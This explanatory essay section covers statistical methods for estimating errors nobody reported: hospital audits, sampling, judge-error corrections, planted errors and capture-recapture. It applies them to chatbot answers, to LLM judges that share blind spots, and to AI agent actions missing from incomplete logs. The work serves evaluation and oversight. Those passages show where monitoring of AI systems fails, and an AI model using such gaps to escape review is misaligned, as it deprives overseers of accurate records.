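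## Estimating undetected failures with audits and planted errors

A developer can measure failures without waiting for complaints by using a method from hospitals. Researchers there have read the records of randomly chosen patients to work out how much harm staff reports miss.

In *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (2011), Classen, Resar and colleagues used three methods to look for injuries caused by medical care among 795 patients admitted to three large American hospitals in October 2004. In the most thorough method, reviewers searched each patient's record for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or an antidote, and investigated whether care had injured the patient. Doctors then checked the findings. This review found 354 injuries. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems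 found 4, or 1% of the 393 injuries in the study. The three counts add up to 393, so either no injury was found by more than one method or the researchers credited each injury to only one. In the second case, staff may have reported somewhat more than 1% of the injuries.

These hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. At one of them, a separate team read each patient's full record. Measured against that team's findings, the trigger review had identified 94.9% of the harmed patients and voluntary reporting had identified none. Even the best method finds only what somebody wrote down, and Classen and colleagues say their totals are probably a minimum. Their 393 events also include injuries that nobody could have prevented, so the figure counts harm rather than mistakes.

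*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS OIG), made the same comparison nationally. It found that incident reports captured about 14% of the harm events among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Staff had not considered another 61% of the events reportable. The remaining 25% were events that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. A more convenient form might have recovered some of the 25%, but it would have recovered few of the 61%.

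The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to a companion memo, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a review of 770 patients' records found 299 harm events, and hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. The hospitals had captured 94 of the 266, or 35%. They had missed 49%, and their answers left the remaining 16% unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The hospitals therefore captured between 35% and 51% of the 266 events.

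Much of the rise from 14% may have come from hospitals looking for harm rather than from staff reporting more of it. The earlier study counted incident reports, while the later one also counted events that hospitals found through "other surveillance systems". Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals most often found the captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or by monitoring patients in real time (40%). Hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

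### Sampling the answers that nobody flagged

An AI company can do something similar with a two-stage audit. It first divides answers by whether users flagged them, and reviewers then check a random sample from each group against ground truth. Suppose users flag 1,000 of 100,000 answers. Reviewers check all 1,000, along with a random sample of 1,000 from the 99,000 unflagged answers.

| | Flagged answers | Unflagged answers |
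|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 800 | 40 |
| Share wrong | 80% | 4% |
| **Estimated errors** | **800** | **3,960** |

The estimate is 4,760 errors, of which users caught 800, or about 17%. Each error in the unflagged sample counts as 99 errors. This is the inverse-probability weighting described earlier, except that here the company chose the sampling probability and so knows it exactly.

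These estimates are uncertain because they come from a sample. With 40 errors in 1,000 answers, the 95% interval for the unflagged error rate is about 3.0% to 5.4%, so the total number of errors could be roughly 3,700 to 6,100, and the detection rate could be 13% to 22%. That is precise enough to reject the idea that users notice most errors, but a company would need a larger sample to tell whether detection had fallen from 17% to 15%.

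Rare failures are harder to measure. If reviewers find no errors in 1,000 unflagged answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 errors among the 99,000. The rule of thumb is that the upper limit is three divided by the sample size. A company that cares most about legal and medical answers can sample those more heavily, as long as it weights the results to account for this. A false deadline given to a tenant is much more likely to turn up among 1,000 legal answers than among 1,000 answers of every kind.

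### Verification bias

The second sample has to be random, and its results have to be weighted correctly. Reviewers in the example found 840 errors, 800 of which users had flagged. A manager who used the counts from the checked answers without weighting them would wrongly conclude that users catch 95% of errors.

Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

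The usual correction, which the statisticians Begg and Greenes proposed, takes the cancer rate among the biopsied patients in each scan group and applies it to the whole group. Two thirds of 100 abnormal scans gives about 67 cancers, and an eighth of 400 normal scans gives 50. The scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%. The two-stage audit uses the same calculation, with the user's flag in place of the scan and the reviewer's check in place of the biopsy.

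The method assumes that, within each group, who gets checked is unrelated to who is ill. This is doubtful in medicine, because a doctor who orders a biopsy after a normal scan probably has another reason to worry. A company can satisfy the assumption by choosing answers to check at random. If reviewers instead pick unflagged answers that look suspicious, they violate the assumption and would also tend to miss convincing errors.

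The corrected figure depends heavily on a few missed cases. If biopsies had found one cancer among the normal scans instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%, and with none it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because no missed case was found among the women checked. A single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. An audit that finds no unflagged errors has the same weakness, so a claim that users catch every error should state how many unflagged answers were checked.

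### When the auditor makes mistakes

The estimate so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If they miss half of the errors in the unflagged sample, it contains 80 errors instead of the 40 they found, the estimated total rises to 8,720, and users caught about 9% of them. Reviewers can also reject correct answers. Both problems grow when checking 100,000 answers by hand costs too much and a company replaces people with an LLM judge, a language model that grades other systems' outputs.

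Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of real errors that the judge flags. Specificity, $c$, is the share of correct answers that it clears. If $\pi$ is the true error rate, the share of answers that the judge flags is

$$f = s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi),$$

that is, the errors it catches plus its false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

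$$\pi = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 6% of answers, catches 60% of errors and clears 99% of correct answers. The true error rate is then (0.06 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.05/0.59, or about 8.5%. Out of 100,000 answers, about 8,475 are wrong. The judge catches 5,085 of them and wrongly flags 915 correct answers, for a total of 6,000 flags.

When errors are uncommon, small changes in specificity have a large effect on the estimated error rate. If the judge clears 95% of correct answers instead of 99%, the same 6% implies a true rate of 1.8%. At 93% the formula gives a negative rate, so the assumed error rates cannot be right for these answers.

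*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) shows that the corrected estimate can be imprecise when there are few validation data. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity estimate came from another study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. Edwards and colleagues think the lack of suitable data on sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the method.

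AI audits have had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether the titles that language models recommended existed in a given catalogue. For the film catalogue, the researchers had only three labelled examples of titles from outside it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The paper's judge also made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but because these partly cancelled out, the overall rate was off by only four percentage points.

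Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted the formula to LLM judges and worked out confidence intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Once a judge has graded a very large number of answers, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human-labelled examples. In one case, the judge recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, and people had to label about 200 examples to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

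Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every new model can make comparisons between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. In the raw grades from one judge, Mistral Large, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower. After a correction that used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points lower, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

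The correction made matters worse because the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), the judge scored 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

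A method called prediction-powered inference did better. It starts with the error rate that reviewers find in a random sample of each model's answers. The judge grades all the answers, including the sample, and the method uses its grades only to correct for chance differences between the two. If the judge flags 7% of the sample but 6% of all answers, the sample probably has a higher error rate than the full set, so the method lowers the estimate slightly. When the judge is poor, the method gives its grades little weight and relies mostly on the reviewers' labels. In the biology test, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises researchers to weaken their claims when a judge performs this badly, rather than search for the estimator with the best result.

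### Judges that share the model's blind spots

A language model judge's sensitivity depends on which model's errors it is grading. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so a judge may rely on the same outdated statute as the chatbot and miss the error.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company.

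Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose a chatbot accepts 10% of false claims and a judge accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5% of false claims, so the judge misses one in twenty of the chatbot's errors. If the judge's errors all fall on claims the chatbot also accepts, both accept 5%, and the judge misses half. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, and a company that measured the judge's sensitivity on another model's mistakes could not tell which case applied.

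In tests where 15 openly available models judged fixed claims, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may overlap more when one model grades another's writing.

Choosing a judge from a different company, a common precaution, may not help much. When the researchers read the models' internal activity instead of their answers, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). By one method of reading that activity, both models in a cross-family pair accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. By another method, the cross-family figure was slightly higher. Adding more judges also has limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine carried about as much information as two independent judges.

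Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they both accept the true claim as well. The contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other four pairs, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so the check misses the error. The check therefore gives only a minimum, and it works worst on models whose errors don't contradict their other answers.

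For these reasons, people who look up the answers have to label at least part of any audit. They should label it before seeing the judge's verdict, which can sway them. The film-catalogue researchers acknowledge that their labelling form displayed the verdict.

### Planted errors

A reviewer's detection rate cannot be estimated from that reviewer's count alone. Gadrich and Katriel (2017) explain in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* that one inspector's count depends only on the number of defects multiplied by the chance of spotting each one. One solution is to compare two inspectors, which the next section covers. Another is to plant errors and see how many of them reviewers find.

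Suppose a company plants 100 errors among the answers that its reviewers check. The reviewers catch 40 of them, along with 200 natural errors. If natural errors are equally easy to spot, the reviewers caught 40% of those too, so there were 200/0.4 = 500 natural errors and they missed 300. Because the 40% is based on only 100 planted errors, the plausible range for the total number of natural errors is about 400 to 650.

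The estimate is too low if natural errors are harder to see than planted ones. If reviewers caught only 20% of the natural errors, there were 1,000. This is a real risk because people can only plant errors they think of, and the most convincing mistakes are ones that wouldn't occur to them. The estimate also depends on the mix of error types. In the next table, the reviewers again catch 40 of 100 planted errors and 200 natural ones, but the company counts plain and confident errors separately.

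| | Plain errors | Confident errors | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Planted and caught | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Natural and caught | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| **Estimated natural errors** | **200** | **600** | **800** |

The pooled estimate of 500 errors is 300 too low, and all the missing errors are confident ones. A company that plants only typing mistakes and broken links will learn only how well its reviewers find those kinds of errors.

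Software engineers have used this approach for decades. In mutation testing, a tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than", and counts how many of the altered versions fail the program's tests. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (Xue, 2026) cites research in which test suites that caught more of these planted faults also tended to catch more real ones. This supports using planted faults to choose the better of two test suites, but it doesn't establish that a suite catches the same share of real faults as planted ones.

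Xue's own experiments, in which language models audited AI trading agents' records containing planted rule violations, show two further ways the method can go wrong. In the first version, one alteration had broken two rules, but the answer key listed only one. An auditor that reported the unlisted violation lost marks for a valid finding. Xue then built matched tasks with zero, one or two violations. The auditor that most often found both planted violations also reported problems in 98 of the 100 clean records, and it named exactly the right pair in only 21 of 100 cases. Planted errors measure only sensitivity, so a test also needs clean items; without them, the auditor that reports problems most readily will score best.

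Airports test screeners with planted threats while they screen real passengers' luggage. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun or knife into the X-ray image of a bag and afterwards notifies the screener that the threat was fictional. Supervisors can then measure what share of these threats each screener catches. The planted threats also counteract the prevalence effect described earlier, so the measured rate applies only while the planting continues. If the airport stopped, screeners would see almost no threats and would probably miss a larger share of them.

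The practice is acceptable at airports because the deception lasts seconds and the employees being tested know that the system exists. A company that planted a false rent deadline in a tenant's chat would be causing the harm it wanted to count, and a correction might arrive after the tenant had closed the app or told a neighbour. Companies can instead plant errors among answers that paid reviewers check, or recruit volunteers who know that some answers will be false and are corrected immediately, but both groups are likely to be more alert than ordinary users. Planting harmless mistakes in live conversations, such as a wrong film date, avoids most of the danger but measures how carefully people read things that don't matter to them.

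Several experiments described earlier used planted errors in this safer form, including the trials that gave doctors altered ChatGPT recommendations. Their detection rates show how much people can miss, but a company cannot simply divide its complaint count by one of these rates, because its users, tasks and errors all differ from those in the experiments.

### Audits of AI systems in use

Published audits of chatbots differ most in how they draw their samples. OpenAI audited GPT-5.4 Thinking with the method described earlier, in which a new model rewrites the last reply in past conversations and software labels the result. The conversations were broadly representative of recent use of the previous model. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000 replies.

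Measuring a rate that low requires a very accurate grader. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 acceptable replies would produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than twice the estimated number of violations. OpenAI treats the figures mainly as a check for large increases, and warns that use changes over time and that the setting of a real conversation is hard to recreate. Because a second test in the same document uses conversations that earlier models had handled badly, it cannot estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use.

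For the GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, OpenAI also compared its factual grader with people. The grader picked out and checked the claims in replies to representative ChatGPT prompts. People who independently assessed the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

That agreement rate is hard to use in the Rogan-Gladen formula, which needs sensitivity and specificity separately. If 10% of claims are false, a grader that approved every claim would agree with a perfect human 90% of the time and catch none of the false ones. If the people missed errors that the grader found, their labels cannot serve as ground truth without further checking. The people also assessed only the claims that the grader picked out, so they would not have seen a false statement that it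 passed over.

OpenAI based its October 2025 estimates of mental distress on signs in users' conversations, not on user reports. It estimated that 0.07% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as mentioned earlier, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. It cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers considerably.

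The Rogan-Gladen formula shows how much missed cases and false alarms change the estimate. Suppose the 0.07% is the share of users that the software flagged, and that it catches 80% of the people who show these signs. With no false alarms, the true share would be about 0.09%, or 700,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. If the software wrongly flags one in 2,000 unaffected users, the true share would be about 0.025%, or 200,000 people. Both estimates are based on what people typed, so they don't count diagnoses and they leave out anyone whose messages gave no sign.

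The largest audit by outsiders in 2025 came from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%.

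The journalists could check answers against their own reporting, so they could find errors that looked plausible. But the broadcasters chose the questions and put them to the assistants themselves, so the 45% rate applies only to that set of questions. People's everyday questions about the news could be easier or harder. Broadcasters also have a stake in the result because assistants compete with them for readers, although clear-cut errors, such as naming a former office-holder as the current one, leave little room for bias. To learn what share of such errors readers notice, the reviewers would have needed a random sample of real users' questions and a record of which answers those users challenged.

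## Estimating undetected failures from overlapping reports

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of errors from the overlap between two incomplete lists of them, such as those that users flagged and those that an LLM judge found. A company may have such lists even if it has never audited a random sample. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. For example, they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

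Suppose users flag 200 errors in a month of conversations. A judge grades the same conversations and finds 300 errors, 60 of which users also flagged. The judge therefore found 30% of the errors that users flagged. If it also found 30% of all errors, the total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. The two lists together contain 440 errors, so both missed about 560.

In symbols, let $N$ be the number of errors and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares that appear on each list. If the lists are independent, their expected lengths are $n_1 = Np_1$ and $n_2 = Np_2$, and the expected overlap is $m = Np_1p_2$. Multiplying the two lengths and dividing by the overlap cancels the unknown detection rates and gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

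$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

This is unstable when the overlap is small. If the lists hold 20 and 30 errors with one in common, the estimate is 600, and with none in common the formula divides by zero. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for small counts:

$$\hat{N}_C = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1.$$

The corrected estimate is about 325 when the overlap is one and 650 when it is zero. For the larger lists above, it is 991, so the correction makes little difference.

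### Four assumptions

Both formulas rest on four assumptions:

- *A fixed population.* Both lists cover the same conversations. If users' complaints come from April and the judge grades a mixture of April and May, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.
- *Exact matching.* The company can tell when two entries refer to the same error, and every entry is a real error.
- *Independent lists.* An error's presence on one list does not change its chance of being on the other. If the chatbot shows users the judge's warnings, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If the company sends only unflagged conversations to the judge, they will overlap too little.
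- *Equal chances.* Each list has the same chance of catching every error. It is enough for one of the two lists to meet this condition, and a random audit does so by design. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, use a random sample of cancer patients in this way.

Matching reports of chatbot errors is harder than recognizing marked fish. A user may write only "this is wrong" under a reply that contains three mistakes, and the judge may have found just one. Treating different mistakes as the same one lowers the estimate, while failing to match reports of the same mistake raises it. False alarms also raise it, because they lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, show that if one list is complete and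 accurate, the estimate equals the true number divided by the other list's precision, the share of its entries that are real. They searched the text of a computer-checked proof for places that used each definition. About 82% of the results were real uses, so the estimate was about 1.22 times the true number.

An LLM judge can produce many false alarms if the prompt suggests how many errors to expect. In one case from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error in a passage that contained four. When the prompt suggested six, it reported six, five of them trivial or invented.

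If two reviewers record only how many errors they found in each document, there is no way to tell which errors both of them found, but Gadrich and Katriel show that the counts can still be enough to estimate the total. Their simplest estimate multiplies the reviewers' average counts and divides by the covariance, which measures how far the two counts rise and fall together. If the averages are 2 and 3 errors per document and the covariance is 1, the estimate is 6 errors per document. This method needs more documents than matching does, and it also assumes that errors fall on documents at random at a constant rate. If some documents are harder than others, both reviewers will find more errors in them, which will raise the covariance and lower the estimate.

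### Why confident errors break the estimate

Some errors are harder to detect than others, and judges often miss the same ones that users miss. Suppose a chatbot makes 600 obvious errors and 1,400 confidently stated ones. Users catch 30% of the obvious errors and 5% of the confident ones, while a judge catches 50% and 10%. Within each kind, whether users catch an error is independent of whether the judge does.

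| | Plain errors | Confident errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| On the users' list | 180 | 70 | 250 |
| On the judge's list | 300 | 140 | 440 |
| On both lists | 90 | 7 | 97 |
| On at least one list | 390 | 203 | 593 |
| **Estimate from the overlap** | **600** | **1,400** | **1,134** |

A company that pools all errors would estimate the total at 250 × 440 / 97, or about 1,134, when the true total is 2,000. It would conclude that 541 errors were on neither list, when the actual number is 1,407. The judge caught 39% of the errors on the users' list but only 22% of all errors, because the users' list was mostly plain errors, which are also easy for the judge to catch.

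The size of the bias depends on the covariance between the two detection rates across errors:

$$\hat{N} \approx N \times \frac{\bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2}{\bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \operatorname{cov}(p_1,p_2)},$$

where the bars mark averages over all errors. If errors that are hard for one detector are also hard for the other, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low.

The bias can also create a false improvement over time. If an earlier model had made 1,000 errors of each kind, users would have flagged 350, the judge would have found 600, and 155 would have been on both lists, for an estimate of 1,355. From that model to the one in the table, complaints fall by 29% and the capture-recapture estimate falls by 16%, although the number of errors is the same. The estimate is less misleading than the complaint count, but it still falls when it should not.

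### Separating the kinds of error

The simplest correction is to estimate plain and confident errors separately and add the results, which gives exactly 2,000 for the figures in the table. Statisticians call this stratifying. *drpop* (2021), a software package for such estimates, uses a more general version that assumes the lists are independent only among cases that share the same measured traits, such as subject, length and type of user.

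Stratifying leaves fewer errors in each group. The estimate for confident errors depends on only seven matches. Chance alone could easily have produced four or ten, which would change the estimate to 2,450 or 980.

It also fails if errors still differ within a group. Suppose 200 of the confident errors are slightly odd, and users catch 20% of them and the judge 40%. The other 1,200 look perfect, and users catch 2.5% of them and the judge 5%. The lists still contain 70 and 140 confident errors, but they now share about 17.5 on average. The estimate falls to 560, although there are still 1,400. The company would need to separate the perfect-looking errors from the odd ones, and it has few perfect-looking ones to learn from.

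### Chao's lower bound

In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a method that accepts unequal chances of detection and settles for a minimum. It suits cases where many similar reviewers read the same answers. Let $f_1$ be the number of errors that exactly one reviewer found and $f_2$ the number that exactly two found. The expected number that nobody found, $f_0$, then satisfies

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

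If reviewers find an error $\lambda$ times on average, and each reviewer has only a small chance of finding it, the probabilities of zero, one and two detections are about $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\lambda^2e^{-\lambda}/2$. The two sides of the formula are equal when every error has the same $\lambda$, but when $\lambda$ varies between errors, the left side is larger by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

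Chao's minimum can be far below the true total. Suppose reviewers find each plain error once on average and each confident error 0.1 times, with 600 and 1,400 errors as before. They should find about 513 errors in all, 347 of them once and 117 twice. The formula adds 347²/(2 × 117), or about 515, for a minimum of 1,028, while the true total is 2,000. The minimum is still useful, since a company that has found 513 errors learns that it has probably missed at least as many again. But the formula gives no upper limit, and it assumes that reviewers work independently on each error.

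### Adding a third list

With three lists, a company can allow some dependence between them. A log-linear model represents the logarithm of the expected number of errors in each combination of lists as a sum. The sum has a baseline, a term for each list, and a term for each pair that tend to catch the same errors. The usual model leaves out only the last possible term, for an interaction among all three lists. If $n_{101}$ is the number of errors on the first and third lists but not the second, and so on, the estimated number on no list is

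$$\hat{n}_{000} = \frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}.$$

Suppose the company adds a second judge that catches 40% of plain errors and 8% of confident ones, again independently within each kind. The three lists should now contain about 773 errors, and the formula adds 778, for a total of about 1,551. This estimate is much closer to the true total of 2,000 than 1,134 was, but it is still more than a fifth too low because the pair terms account for only part of the difference between plain and confident errors.

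Small counts also make the formula's estimates unreliable. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates a three-list survey with an imaginary population of 100, of whom 51 are on at least one list and one is on all three. The formula estimates that 74 people are missing from the lists, but the true number is 49. With one more person on all three lists, it would estimate 148.

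Researchers often drop some of the pair terms to make estimates more stable. They can check that choice against the data, unlike the omission of the three-way term.

### Putting limits on the dependence

Sun and colleagues recommend stating how strong the dependence could plausibly be and reporting a range. For two lists, they measure dependence with an odds ratio, which is the odds that the judge catches an error users flagged divided by the odds that it catches one they missed. In the two-class example, the judge caught 97 of the flagged errors and missed 153, for odds of 0.63. It caught 343 of the unflagged errors and missed 1,407, for odds of 0.24. The odds ratio is 2.6; it would be 1 if the lists were independent.

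If the company knew this ratio, it could multiply the 541 missing errors in the simple estimate by 2.6 to get the correct number. If it knew only that the ratio was between 1 and 3, it could report a total between 1,134 and 2,216, before allowing for chance. But if it assumed a maximum of 2, the range would end at 1,675 and would not include the true total.

The limits have to come from knowledge of how people and software compile the lists. For example, Sun and colleagues note that death certificates and hospital records both tend to include severe cancers, so the two probably overlap more than they would by chance. For a chatbot, planted errors could show how often users and the judge miss the same errors, if the planted ones resemble natural ones.

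### Failures missing from every list

Data from the lists cannot confirm the assumption about failures missing from all of them. Suppose the chatbot in the example also made 10,000 errors that neither users nor the judge could recognise. The lists would still contain 250 and 440 errors, with 97 in common, and every estimate above would be the same.

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that, for any number of lists, two models can fit the observed counts equally well and give totals that differ by any amount. The totals differ because each model makes a different assumption about the unobserved cases. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the total is right. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise researchers not to publish an estimate if they cannot justify its assumption from what they know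 about the data.

Language models have such blind spots. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 verified errors in scientific manuscripts. Given only the text and an ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims and Qwen caught 28%, but neither caught any errors that reversed the direction of a trend. Someone who combined their findings would have had no data from which to estimate how many trend errors both had missed, and the good results on statistical claims would not have revealed this gap.

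### Agent actions missing from incomplete logs

Capture-recapture can work well when records go missing for reasons unrelated to their content. Theodoro (2026) tested this on the actions of AI agents in November 2026, in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*. Agents' logs lose entries when the software that forwards them stops working. A missing action is not necessarily a failure, but nobody can review a harmful action that no log contains.

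Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that kept a complete count of the agents' actions. The estimates used only three incomplete records: telemetry (activity reports) from the programs that sent the actions, access logs from the servers that received them, and the final state of the system, which did not show changes that an agent later overwrote or undid. In the main condition, Theodoro stopped the software that forwarded the telemetry and access logs and restarted it 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three records.

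An outage removes the same actions from both sets of logs, so the estimate treats the two sets as one list and uses the final state as the second list. Theodoro also widened the 95% interval because many actions can be lost together.

The interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs that Theodoro scored, or 97%. Another 23 planned runs had technical faults, many apparently because the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was low on battery. Counting those as misses gives 269 of 300, or 89.7%, which is too few to establish that the method meets the 90% standard Theodoro set in advance. The median error was about four actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions. An interval based only on the two sets of logs, without the final state, contained the true count in just 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average.

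Those results come from one test system, and the 277 tests were not independent because the runs reused the same sessions. Theodoro's simulations also show that the method can easily fail. When each record had the same chance of loss, about 95% of intervals contained the true count. This fell to 65% when loss was a tenth higher for actions that the final state could not show, and to 19% when it was a fifth higher. The intervals were barely wider, so a user could not have detected the problem from the output. In one of two simulated workplaces, matching records by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier, also reduced the share of intervals containing the true count, from 95% to 40%.

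Unnoticed chatbot errors are more like the simulations where the method failed than the outage where it worked well. An outage loses whatever arrives during it, but users and judges miss an error because of what it looks like. For each run, Theodoro calculated the odds ratio at which the two-list estimate would have been exactly right. The median was 1.04, and half of the runs were between 0.83 and 1.29. In the two-class example, the odds ratio was 2.6.

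### Software inspections and security audits

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to judge whether a document needs another inspection. In the first such study, as described by Takamatsu and colleagues, Eick and colleagues treated each inspector's findings as a separate list in 13 review sessions. Nobody could check the estimates because the true number of defects was unknown. Briand and colleagues later put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four documents and compared the estimates with the true numbers.

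Estimates from overlapping reports tend to be too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, attributes this to assumptions that software does not fully meet, and proposes a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough and the underestimate was substantial. A company with one list of failures from users and one from a judge has the equivalent of only two inspectors. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, reports that most evaluations recommended a model in which some defects are harder to find than others, and that more experience of using the method in practice is needed.

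Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models' own findings. Theodoro cites a 2026 preprint in which Hirashima estimates how complete a security audit of a web application is when a language model examines it from several angles. The overlap between the resulting lists indicates how many weaknesses remain. But a single model may overlook the same weakness every time. If five passes each found the same 12 weaknesses, the estimate would be 12, no matter how many others the model couldn't recognise. Another project that Theodoro cites used several LLM judges to count labelling errors in data. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

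### Detection-controlled estimation

Economists have a method that needs only one list, if that list shows who inspected each case. Feinstein (1990) developed it in *Detection Controlled Estimation* for violations that inspectors may miss. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that case $i$ contains a violation, and $\delta_i$ the probability that the inspector detects a violation if there is one. A recorded violation then has probability $\pi_i\delta_i$. A record of no violation has probability $1-\pi_i\delta_i$, because there may have been no violation or the inspector may have missed it. The method lets $\pi_i$ depend on features of the case and $\delta_i$ on features of the inspector, and finds the values that best explain the whole set of records.

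*An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) extended this to inspectors who find only part of a violation and applied it to US tax audits from 1982 and 1985. Some examiners consistently found more evasion than others, which helped separate evasion from detection. Feinstein estimated that the average examiner detected about half of the evasion, so estimating the total meant multiplying detected amounts by 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985.

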